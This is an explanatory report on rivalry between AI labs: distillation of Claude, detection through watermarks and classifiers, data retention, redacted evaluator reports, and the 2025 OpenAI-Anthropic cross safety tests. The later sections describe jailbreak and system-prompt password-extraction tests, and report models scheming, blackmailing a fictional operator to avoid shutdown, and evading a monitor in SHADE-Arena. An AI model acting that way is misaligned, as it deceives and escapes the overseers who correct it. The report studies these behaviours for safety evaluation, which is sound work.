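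Providers watch closely for requests for reasoning because written-out solutions are good training material. DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed answer and write it down step by step. It also prompted Claude to grade answers against a marking scheme. Anthropic has built *classifiers*, programs that sort requests into categories, to recognise attempts to draw out reasoning. It has also built separate tools to find coordinated accounts.

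A lab's requests can also look much like those of ordinary businesses. According to Interconnects, most distillation is "rather benign" and uses a model to process and refine data the lab already has. Insurers and law firms also clean large collections of text by sending the same instructions thousands of times.

The content of requests is even less helpful when they come from real users. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned its answers as their own and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Those requests would have been as varied as normal use. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, allegedly bought saved conversations from data vendors. The original requests had come from users of other services, so searching for SenseTime's accounts would not have found them.

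An engineer fixing software with Claude Code produces traffic very different from that of the repetitive campaigns. The prompts change with each bug, the files come from one codebase, and the work stops when the engineer goes home. Claude Code's harness sends some of the same background instructions for every user, so those instructions don't identify a rival. Nothing in this traffic would cause a distillation classifier to flag the account, and such a classifier would probably have missed the OpenAI engineers Anthropic complained about in 2025.

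The provider might still recognise the employer from names in the code, and the code can also reveal a rival's plans. The US agencies wrote that MiniMax had used Claude Code to develop its own software and had tried to trick it into believing it was a MiniMax product. But finding such clues means inspecting customers' confidential work, and a provider has to decide how much inspection its other customers will tolerate.

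### Forty-five rivals and a thousand innocent customers

Rivals are rare among a large provider's customers, so even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 50 of a provider's 1,000,000 accounts belong to rivals. A test catches 90% of the rivals and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It finds 45 rivals and about 1,000 innocent customers, so the chance that a flagged account belongs to a rival is

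45 / (45 + 1,000) ≈ 0.043,

or about 4%. For half the flagged accounts to be rivals, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0045%, or one innocent account in 22,000.

A second test helps if its mistakes have different causes from the first test's. With the same error rates, it would leave about 40 rivals and one innocent customer flagged. The improvement disappears if both tests go wrong for the same reason. A company that runs automated checks on its software every night may look repetitive, busy and mechanical, and fail three tests of behaviour at once. An identity check is a better second test because it doesn't depend on what the company asked.

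On 24 November 2026, an anonymous customer wrote on the forum Hacker News that Anthropic had wrongly accused their company of distilling Claude and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The customer said the company trained no models and suspected that its automated benchmarks, which ran whenever it changed its AI settings, had triggered the accusation.

KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026) points out that nothing supports the poster's story of a distillation accusation. The poster had not published Anthropic's message or answered questions in the discussion, and two days later Anthropic had not commented publicly. The suspected cause, benchmarking, is still plausible because a benchmark repeatedly sends a fixed set of demanding questions and saves the answers, much as a distillation campaign does. A rival lab that benchmarks Claude with permission would look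 the same.

Anthropic's own figures make it possible to estimate how often such mistakes might occur. Its classifiers have a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, according to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. If the rate were exactly 0.1% for each request, and the errors were independent, a customer who sent 1,000 harmless requests would have at least one blocked with probability

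1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Blocking one request does little harm, but closing an account after a single alarm would soon drive away the heaviest users. Anthropic says it bans accounts when it is confident that a set of requests is part of a distillation campaign or other unauthorised use.

### Watermarks that survive training

A provider that suspects a rival has already trained on its outputs can look for evidence in the rival's model. The most reliable evidence is a pattern that the provider deliberately put in those outputs.

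A *watermark* is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. In a scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues described in 2023, a secret key and the preceding token divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens. The model then slightly favours green ones. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can count them. If a fraction γ of the vocabulary is green and a text of *T* tokens contains *g* green ones, the test computes

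z = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ)).

The z-score measures how many standard deviations the count of green tokens lies above its expected value. With γ = 0.5, ordinary text of 1,000 tokens should contain about 500 green ones. A text with 600 has z ≈ 6.3, a score that fewer than one in a billion ordinary texts would reach by chance.

A student model trained on watermarked answers picks up a faint preference for the same "green" tokens that the watermark favors. Suppose that 51% of its tokens are green instead of the 50% expected by chance. A sample of 1,000 tokens would then contain 10 extra green ones, giving a z-score of only 0.6, which chance could easily produce. With 100,000 tokens, there would be 1,000 extra and the z-score would be 6.3. Collecting 100 times as much text lets the provider detect a pattern one-tenth as strong, provided it does not count repeated phrases as new evidence.

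In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander and colleagues tested whether a watermark in one model's output can be detected in another model trained on that output. They generated text with a chat version of Meta's Llama 2 and trained an earlier Llama model on it. With access to the trained model's weights, they could detect the watermark when only 5% of the training text carried it, with a p-value below 10⁻⁵. A model not trained on watermarked text would produce so strong a result less than once in 100,000 tests, a far lower rate of false alarms than a classifier of requests is likely to achieve. Many Chinese labs publish their weights, so a US provider could often run a similar test on their models.

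Watermarks need not make responses much worse for honest users. Dathathri and colleagues (2024) ran a live test of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which uses a different scheme. They compared user feedback on nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no loss of quality. But a watermark works only where the model has a choice of words. Much of a computer program or a calculation has to be exactly right, so there is little room for a watermark in the material that labs most want to distil.

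A positive result also does not show how the text reached the rival's model. The rival may have collected it from web pages where customers had posted it. A provider could narrow this down by using a separate key for each group of suspicious accounts and checking which key's pattern appears in the rival's model.

### Fingerprints and tests of style

A provider can also plant specific answers, sometimes called *fingerprints*. Suppose it gives suspicious accounts an unusual but harmless answer to each of 200 obscure questions. An unrelated model would give the same answer 2% of the time, or about four times in all. If the rival's new model does so 20 times, the probability of that many matches by chance is less than one in 10 million. The method works only if the rival trains on those answers, and customers whom the provider wrongly suspects will also receive them.

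Without planted evidence, the provider has to rely on how closely the rival's model resembles its own. Models have recognisable styles. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun and colleagues trained a classifier that identified with 97.1% accuracy which of five chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, had written a text.

However, a student model inherits only part of its teacher's style. In *Who Taught You That?* (2025), Wadhwa and colleagues found that shared phrases were an unreliable guide to a student's teacher. Sentence patterns, such as a habitual order of nouns, verbs and adjectives, worked better. Their method chose one teacher from a list, which suits a researcher who knows the list includes the right one. A provider doesn't know this, and the method would name a teacher even for a model that had none.

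False alarms can make a test worthless even when its detection rate sounds impressive. Imagine one that flags 98% of the models trained on Claude's answers and 95% of the models that were not. It might simply be responding to the polite, orderly style that most chatbots share. If a provider thought beforehand that there was a 20% chance a rival had trained on Claude, a positive result would raise that only to

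0.2 × 0.98 / (0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.205.

A test that caught only 60% of distilled models but wrongly flagged 1% of the others would raise the probability that a flagged model was distilled to about 94%. The ratio of the detection rate to the false-positive rate matters far more than the detection rate alone. To measure the false-positive rate, researchers need models known not to have been trained on the teacher's outputs, and these are becoming scarce as chatbot text spreads across the web.

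Anthropic's February and September reports on the Chinese labs mainly describe accounts and requests, and its public case against them has not depended on any of these tests. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but access records alone would not show what Alibaba did with the answers. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training infrastructure, so Anthropic may have seen evidence of the training in that code, though it has not said so.

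### Hiding the reasoning

Providers can also make their outputs less useful for training, even without knowing who is asking. The most common method is to withhold the model's full reasoning. Google normally shows Gemini users a summary instead, and Anthropic has also adopted summaries.

Summarising a model's reasoning makes it less useful to a rival, but the rival can still learn from the summaries. In an Anthropic experiment, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. With summarised reasoning it scored 71.8%, according to 许. Researchers also disagree about how much a model gains from another's reasoning. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* notes conflicting results on whether distillation or reinforcement learning, used alone, improves reasoning more.

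Honest users also lose information. A developer who wants to know why an agent deleted a file sees only a summary, which may leave out the step where the mistake occurred.

Claude's API returns the full reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer's software sends it back with the next message so that Claude can continue from it. Distillers had found ways to make Claude reveal this reasoning by changing the earlier conversation. Anthropic responded with a check it calls preserved thinking. The API returns an error if the instructions, tools or messages before a piece of reasoning have changed. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the check applies to everyone who uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 through the API and, on several other models, to accounts opened since 31 August 2026.

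Many legitimate programs also change the earlier conversation. An agent that works for hours fills its context, so its harness may replace the older messages with a summary. Developers who do this have to adapt their software or let the API discard the old reasoning. Anthropic warns that working without that reasoning can significantly increase the number of tokens Claude writes, which the customer pays for. Leaving the conversation unchanged lowers costs because the API can reuse earlier processing.

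The check also affects comparisons between labs. A lab that runs every model in one harness, with its own way of shortening conversations, now has to make an exception for Claude or test it without some of its reasoning.

Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has charged customers for requests that its safeguards block, as long as the safeguard's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. The charge makes repeated distillation attempts more expensive, but customers blocked by mistake pay it too. Anthropic also sets stricter limits for accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning.

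Anthropic said in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) that "early evidence" suggested its new methods had cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99%. It had also closed tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack, and given up what it called meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens. The lost revenue makes the effort more credible, because distillers pay for what they use and a provider could keep taking their money.

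The percentage is less certain. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so a campaign it could no longer detect would look like one that had stopped. Some distillers may also have switched to other models. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills and moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US lab's leading model because Zhipu's staff considered those models' safeguards weaker.

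### Altering the answers

Some defences change what a suspected distiller receives. Google says it has real-time defences that "can degrade student model performance", but does not explain how they work. The US agencies recommended that providers "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation. Researchers have proposed doing this by choosing tokens that still look natural for the teacher model but mislead a student model trained on them.

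It is hard for a provider to alter its answers in ways that harm a student model trained on them without also harming the people who read them. In Jiang's experiment, deliberate mistakes barely hurt the student's mathematics or coding, but they would have misled a person who received the same answers nearly a third of the time. More careful alterations may work better, but they often reduce the teacher model's accuracy, so the provider has to decide how much quality to give up.

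Wrongly flagging a customer also does more harm when the provider alters answers than when it blocks requests. A customer who gets an error message can complain or switch to another model. If the provider altered answers for every account flagged in the earlier example, about 1,000 innocent customers would unknowingly receive worse work, and some would build it into their products. A rival lab or outside tester running a benchmark from a flagged account would measure a weaker model than other customers get, with no obvious way to tell.

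## What each side can learn from the other's access

A lab that uses a rival's model reveals something about its own work with every request. Providers also show unreleased models to partners, evaluators and sometimes the public, and competitors can learn from what those people see or publish.

### What one coding request contains

Suppose an engineer asks Claude Code to find out why a test of their lab's next model keeps crashing. Claude Code runs on the engineer's computer and sends Anthropic's servers the instruction, the name of the working folder, recent code changes and any notes the team has written for the agent. Claude returns a command to open a file. Claude Code opens the file and sends back its contents, then does the same with the error log.

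Encryption hides this text from anyone who intercepts it, but the servers must decrypt it before Claude can process it. The provider can then log the text with the account, the time and the network address. Claude has no memory of earlier requests, so the software resends the conversation at each step. If the agent opens a file at step 2 of a 30-step job, the next 28 requests will normally contain that file.

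The log might show a folder named "long_context_eval", a model version dated 14 July and an out-of-memory error from a test at 2 million tokens. A reader could infer that the lab had a working version of a new model by mid-July and was testing it on very long texts. They couldn't tell whether the model handled such texts well, or whether the lab would ever release it.

A single coding-agent job exposes little of a lab's code. An agent that reads 20 files of 3,000 tokens each sends 60,000 tokens, or about 0.1% of a 50-million-token codebase. But if 500 engineers each run 20 such jobs a month, the lab sends 600 million tokens a month. Much of that would be repeated, but it would come from the files engineers were working on, from which a rival could learn the most about the next release. Google's rule limiting Claude Code to open-source projects avoided this problem.

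### Test questions and unreleased answers

A lab that benchmarks a rival's model on a private test has to send the model the questions. To score Claude on its internal database migration tasks, OpenAI had to give Claude the tasks, though it could keep the grading code private. If a provider trained on such questions, its next model might score higher without being more capable, and the lab that wrote the test could no longer trust the test.

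A lab that uses a rival's model as a grader gives away more. Each request contains a question, the unreleased model's answer and usually the marking scheme. Suppose the lab sends 1,000 answers to factual questions. The provider could check them itself and, if 800 were right, estimate the new model's accuracy at 80%, with a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2/1,000) ≈ 0.013,

or 1.3 points. It could put the same questions to its own models and learn, weeks before the launch, roughly how far ahead or behind it was. It would first have to work out which lab had sent the answers and that they came from a new model.

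Musk testified that using other AIs to validate one's own was standard practice, so labs may often risk revealing information to rivals. They can avoid this risk by grading with an open-weight model run on their own computers. They can also grade with their own model, but it may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own.

### How long providers keep requests

In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI generally deleted business customers' API requests and answers within 30 days, while Google kept those from its Gemini API for 55 days to detect abuse. None of the four trained on paying API customers' data by default. Staff investigating abuse could read flagged requests, and Anthropic could keep requests that broke its usage policy for up to two years.

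Free and personal accounts had weaker protection. Google used prompts from the free version of the Gemini API to improve its products and let human reviewers read them. In autumn 2025, Anthropic began training on chats and coding sessions from consumer accounts whose owners left a training setting on, and it could keep that data for five years. The xAI engineers who reportedly turned to personal Claude accounts in 2026 may therefore have given Anthropic permission to train on xAI's code.

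As of September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic still said they did not train on customers' data unless the customer opted in, according to Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026). Both collected anonymised metadata to improve their products.

Some customers negotiate *zero data retention*, under which the provider doesn't store a request after processing it. The provider still receives the text, and automatic safeguards can still check it, but nobody can search it later. The provider also can't compare requests over time, which it needs to do to find campaigns spread across many accounts.

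Anthropic gave that reason in June 2026 when it began keeping all prompts and outputs from its Fable and Mythos models for at least 30 days. According to 许, the rule also applied on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms and overrode customers' existing zero-retention agreements. If the rule was still in force when OpenAI tested Claude Fable 5.1 that autumn, using a cloud platform would not have kept OpenAI's private tasks out of stored logs.

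Courts can also override a provider's promise to delete data. In May 2025 a US court hearing *The New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve outputs it would normally have deleted. The order, which lasted until September, covered ordinary API customers but not those with zero-data-retention agreements.

### Restrictions at Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen

Anthropic's June policy worried some large customers. In September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model Use* reported that companies were demanding new guarantees or cutting back their model use because they feared that Anthropic or OpenAI could learn from their intellectual property.

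Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive tasks and relied on its own Nemotron models for internal work. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, pressed Anthropic for an irrevocable promise to retain no data before it would offer the models to its own customers. According to 许, Microsoft also restricted its employees' use of Fable at one point.

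Nvidia's case is the most relevant to rivalry between labs, because Nvidia trains its own models. It also had an alternative ready, so the restriction probably affected it less than it would have affected a company without one.

The reports rely on unnamed people, and none of the companies immediately answered Reuters' requests for comment. The reports contain no allegation that Anthropic misused these customers' data. The companies were reacting to what Anthropic could now keep. Microsoft also stood to gain from such fears, which it was using to sell isolated cloud services and its own AI products.

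### What providers are known to have examined

To enforce its rules, Anthropic has examined requests that rivals sent to Claude. Its reports on Chinese labs describe what DeepSeek asked Claude to do and how Alibaba used Claude to build training infrastructure. Those findings required some analysis of the requests' content as well as the account details. Anthropic has not described a similar examination of the requests OpenAI made in 2025.

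Anthropic can also search on a very large scale. 许 reports that one of Anthropic's alignment assessments, which look for misbehaviour by its models, scanned about 481 million recorded interactions. 许 treats this as proof that customers' data is exposed, but does not say how many of the interactions came from customers. People could not read that many, so software must have done nearly all the scanning.

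许 reports that a New York University mathematician accused OpenAI of training a model on his interactions without permission to solve a mathematical problem. This is closer to what rivals fear, but it remains an allegation and concerns a researcher rather than a competing lab.

There is no public evidence that a provider has used a rival lab's prompts to train a model or decide when to launch one. Outsiders would struggle to find such evidence, because the provider holds the records of who opened which logs. A lab could put an invented fact in its prompts and later check whether the provider's new models reproduce it. This might reveal training on the prompts, but it would not reveal that an employee had read the logs and told a colleague what the lab was working on.

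### Partners and anonymous trials

Providers give away capability information when they let outsiders try a model early. OpenAI had nearly 200 early-access partners for GPT-5.5. If each had an independent 1% chance of leaking something important, the chance of at least one leak would be

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

Confidentiality agreements reduce the risk, but many of the most useful partners also work with competitors. Cursor, for example, may test more than one lab's models before release. OpenAI's decision to withhold future models from Cursor also avoided giving SpaceX an early look at GPT-6 Astra.

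Some labs test unreleased models in public under false names. In the spring of 2024, a model called "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot" appeared on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In May, OpenAI announced GPT-4o and then confirmed that it was the same model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before releasing Llama 4.

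In April 2025 the intermediary OpenRouter offered a free model named Quasar Alpha, which could take in a million tokens at once. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 with the same capacity, and OpenRouter identified Quasar Alpha as an early version of it. Labs have continued to release models anonymously. In August 2026 the Chinese financial site that carried 许's article reported that the Chinese lab Zhipu had claimed Ox Alpha as its own. By then people were using Ox Alpha more than twice as much as DeepSeek.

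During such a trial, a rival can run its own tests on the model and measure the model's speed. It may also recognise the maker from the model's style, although a new model may write differently from its predecessors. It won't learn the price, the launch date or whether the maker will release that version. The maker also learns from the rival's prompts. OpenRouter warned users that Quasar Alpha's maker would log their prompts, so a competitor that ran its private benchmark on the model would have given the maker the questions.

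### What evaluators see and what they may publish

Outside evaluators can see much more than the public can. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, it gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a staff member and 10 business days of API access (METR, 2026). METR could read the model's reasoning, which Anthropic normally only summarizes for customers. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, as it later could for Mythos 5.2.

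METR (2026) assigns information to six levels of confidentiality to prevent leaks. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know that an unreleased model exists and which company made it, and they refer to it by a codename. These measures protect better against careless conversation than against a researcher who later joins a competitor.

Labs have sought stronger protection as evaluators have begun working inside their offices. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies worried that findings could reveal trade secrets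 and that on-site evaluators could take information to rivals.

The proposals included having lab employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators placed at one lab from working at another at the same time. Both would make leaks less likely. But lab staff may speak less freely in front of a colleague, and an evaluator who sees only one lab has less to compare it with.

Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that, according to the two people, both labs had wanted strict control until at least 5 October. One of them added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic replied that the account did not describe all its work with evaluators. It said that those it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It kept the right to review and approve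 new firms' reports while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could disclose large cuts.

The labs' public promises are consistent with their replies only if removing confidential facts does not count as "editorial control." That distinction is reasonable when the facts have little to do with risk. But a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that what labs consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

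### Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment

Some earlier assessments show that redactions need not make a report much less useful. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. METR (2026) also reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and summarized Anthropic's case and the redactions for the public.

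The redactions went much further in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

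Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the information Anthropic showed METR included measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, the computing power spent on each area, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

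METR also found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, so outsiders cannot check one of the conclusions that matter most for predicting what happens next. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report, and suggested that the US Congress subpoena the full version.

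### What the secrecy protects and what it hides

The material METR saw could save a competitor a lot of work. Suppose a rival has ten possible training methods, only one of which works, and testing each costs $20 million. Trying them in random order would take 5.5 tests on average. If one sentence in an evaluator's report identified the right method, the rival would need only one test, saving an average of $90 million. Even a result that names no method can show a rival that an approach is worth pursuing.

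The redactions can also be defended on safety grounds. If AI is speeding up AI research faster than people can manage, publishing Anthropic's methods could help other labs speed up too. Amodei had called in September for companies to "pace the frontier". But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers of the public version cannot tell which purpose a particular cut serves.

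The public version of a risk report can omit information relevant to safety, as Anthropic's August report did. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly stated that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's indicators.

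A competitor would have learned almost nothing about training models from that uncertainty, but it mattered to anyone judging the risk. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but also thought the company had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold by then. Anthropic may only have been condensing a longer discussion for the public, but the shorter version was more reassuring. The public learned of the difference because an outside evaluator had read both versions.

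The same August report shows that a lab can disclose a safety failure that rivals could learn from without helping them build better models. For 11 months, Anthropic did not run its biological weapons safeguards on traffic through the platforms where contractors rate its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

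Anthropic also disclosed Model 2, an unreleased model it had no plans to ship. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The score showed competitors that Anthropic had a better model than those it was selling. It also showed the public that the risk from automated research was greater than the released models suggested, so Anthropic could not disclose that risk without also informing competitors.

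When publication would help competitors, a lab can still show the evidence to someone who will keep it confidential. In November 2026, the UK House of Commons business committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused in her reply, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify and called this "a trade-off".

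The same day, Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. He accepted the case for not publishing commercial secrets and asked for a confidential copy instead.

Anthropic has a weaker case for withholding the evidence from the committee than for withholding it from the public. Committees sometimes leak, but Anthropic had already trusted METR's researchers with the same evidence. The public also cannot assume that a government body will see what the committee cannot, because testing is largely voluntary. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.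 Byrne asked for the confidential copy by 11 December.

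## Access that rivals agree on for safety testing

Rivals sometimes agree to let each other test their models. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published the results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*. o3 and o4-mini are *reasoning models*, which work through a problem before they answer.

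Customers could already use all six models, so the exercise did not test pre-release access. OpenAI's four models ran ChatGPT at the time, and OpenAI's testers used Claude through a public API. GPT-5 came out after the tests but before the reports, so Anthropic's results do not cover it.

OpenAI (2025) reported that, for the exercise, both labs gave testers access that ordinary customers lacked by relaxing some "model-external safeguards", the filters around a model that can block a request or an answer. This made refusals better evidence of how each lab had trained its models.

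### OpenAI's tests of Claude

OpenAI first tested the *instruction hierarchy*, the rule that a model should put its maker's policies first, then the instructions of the developer who built the product, then the user's request. In one test, the developer's instructions contained a password and the user tried to extract it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000. On a harder version, the Claude models matched or slightly beat o3, though OpenAI published one case in which Opus 4 identified the attack and declined to reveal the password, but included it in the explanation of its refusal.

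Claude also did slightly better than o3 when a user pushed it, over several turns, to break the developer's instructions. OpenAI had expected this because its red-teamers had found the prompts by attacking OpenAI's own models, and the testers then replayed them to Claude. Reusing old attacks in this way may make a rival's model look more robust than it is. For example, if two models each fail on 10% of all possible attacks and their weaknesses are unrelated, 200 attacks that all worked on the first model would work only about 20 times on the second.

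The next group of tests covered *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to get a model to do what it would normally refuse. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways, for example by translating it or adding distracting instructions. A program graded the answers, and the main score averaged only the most harmful tenth. Claude scored a little below o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the failures, OpenAI's researchers concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the grading program, which often marked a polite redirection as compliance.

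The scoring rule makes such mistakes expensive. Suppose a model resists all 1,200 attempts, but the grader wrongly marks 3% of them, or 36, as fully harmful. Those 36 all fall in the worst 120, and the model's score drops from a perfect 1 to

1 − 36/120 = 0.70.

Claude did have a real weakness. It was more likely than o3 to answer a harmful question rephrased as a question about the past.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* summarises the two reports as showing that reasoning models resist jailbreaks better than general chat models. That holds for OpenAI's models, but less consistently for Claude. In another test, the model had to act as a maths tutor who never gives away the answer, while a student argued with it in ordinary language. Sonnet 4 without reasoning did better than Opus 4 with reasoning.

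On difficult factual questions without web browsing, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less and made more false statements. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, because a model that refuses less can also give more correct answers. For example, out of 100 questions, a hypothetical model that declines 70 might get 15 right and 15 wrong, while one that declines 10 might get 40 right and 50 wrong.

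OpenAI's last group of tests checked for *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues an aim its operators would not approve of. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports an average rate below 25% across the models. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates. Opus 4 schemed more with reasoning than without it, and o4-mini did about as badly.

### Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models

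Anthropic mostly used simulated situations. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic looked for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with misuse, and the ability to undermine safety tests and human oversight.

Anthropic rated o3 above its own Claude Opus 4 on most measures, according to a summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Anthropic was more worried about GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which helped with harmful requests more readily than Claude did. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that these included requests for detailed instructions for making drugs, and IBTimes UK adds bomb recipes and plans for terrorist attacks. Engadget grouped o4-mini with o3 as comparable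 to Anthropic's models. Both descriptions of o4-mini can be right, since a model can do well overall but badly on misuse.

Models from both Anthropic and OpenAI sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional operator who was about to shut them down. Anthropic also ran SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model does an assigned job while trying to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. The Claude models succeeded more often than OpenAI's, which Anthropic attributed largely to the Claude models' greater skill as agents.

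Neither lab concluded that any of the models was seriously misaligned, and both warned against using the results to rank the models. Each lab knew its own models better than its rival's and had adjusted its tests very little. The test scenarios were also deliberately extreme, so the rate of blackmail in a simulation is not an estimate of how often customers would encounter it.

The exercise took a few weeks, and OpenAI called it valuable, but the lessons it listed were modest. It wrote that the faults Anthropic had found generally matched its existing research priorities, and it did not name a serious fault that it had missed. It also welcomed tests on subjects it had covered less, such as bizarre behaviour and whistleblowing.

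### After the tests

Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's API access on 29 July, a few weeks after the tests ended and about four weeks before the reports appeared. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the withdrawal was unrelated to the tests (Zeff, 2025, *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*). He expected competition to remain fierce even as safety teams worked together. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said he wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access to Claude and hoped such work would happen more regularly. Both men hoped to cover more subjects and future models.

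In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had come close to an agreement on further testing. *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, summarised the terms of the deal, which would have been legally binding. Each lab would have tested the other's commercial models through the API for vulnerabilities and possible dangers, and promised not to keep the other's data. The deal excluded unreleased models, so even this more formal arrangement would not have given either lab pre-release access.

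According to a podcast's summary of the reporting, quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), the deal reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned it "for unknown reasons". Ehsan's own explanation is that revealing weaknesses hurts a lab immediately, while everyone shares the safety benefit. That may be right, but neither company has confirmed it.

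Neither lab has published a second mutual testing exercise, but labs still test rivals' models on their own initiative. In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) described simulations of misbehaviour by AI agents that it had run on at least 14 models, eight of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese labs DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Such a study needs no negotiation, but the tester gets only the access that the provider gives other customers.

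Rivals may also cooperate by setting shared safety standards. OpenAI said in September that it was working on safety measures with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The three companies then planned their own safety standards body, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A common set of tests would remove some of the inconsistencies that OpenAI and Anthropic complained of in 2025.

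### Institutes and independent evaluators

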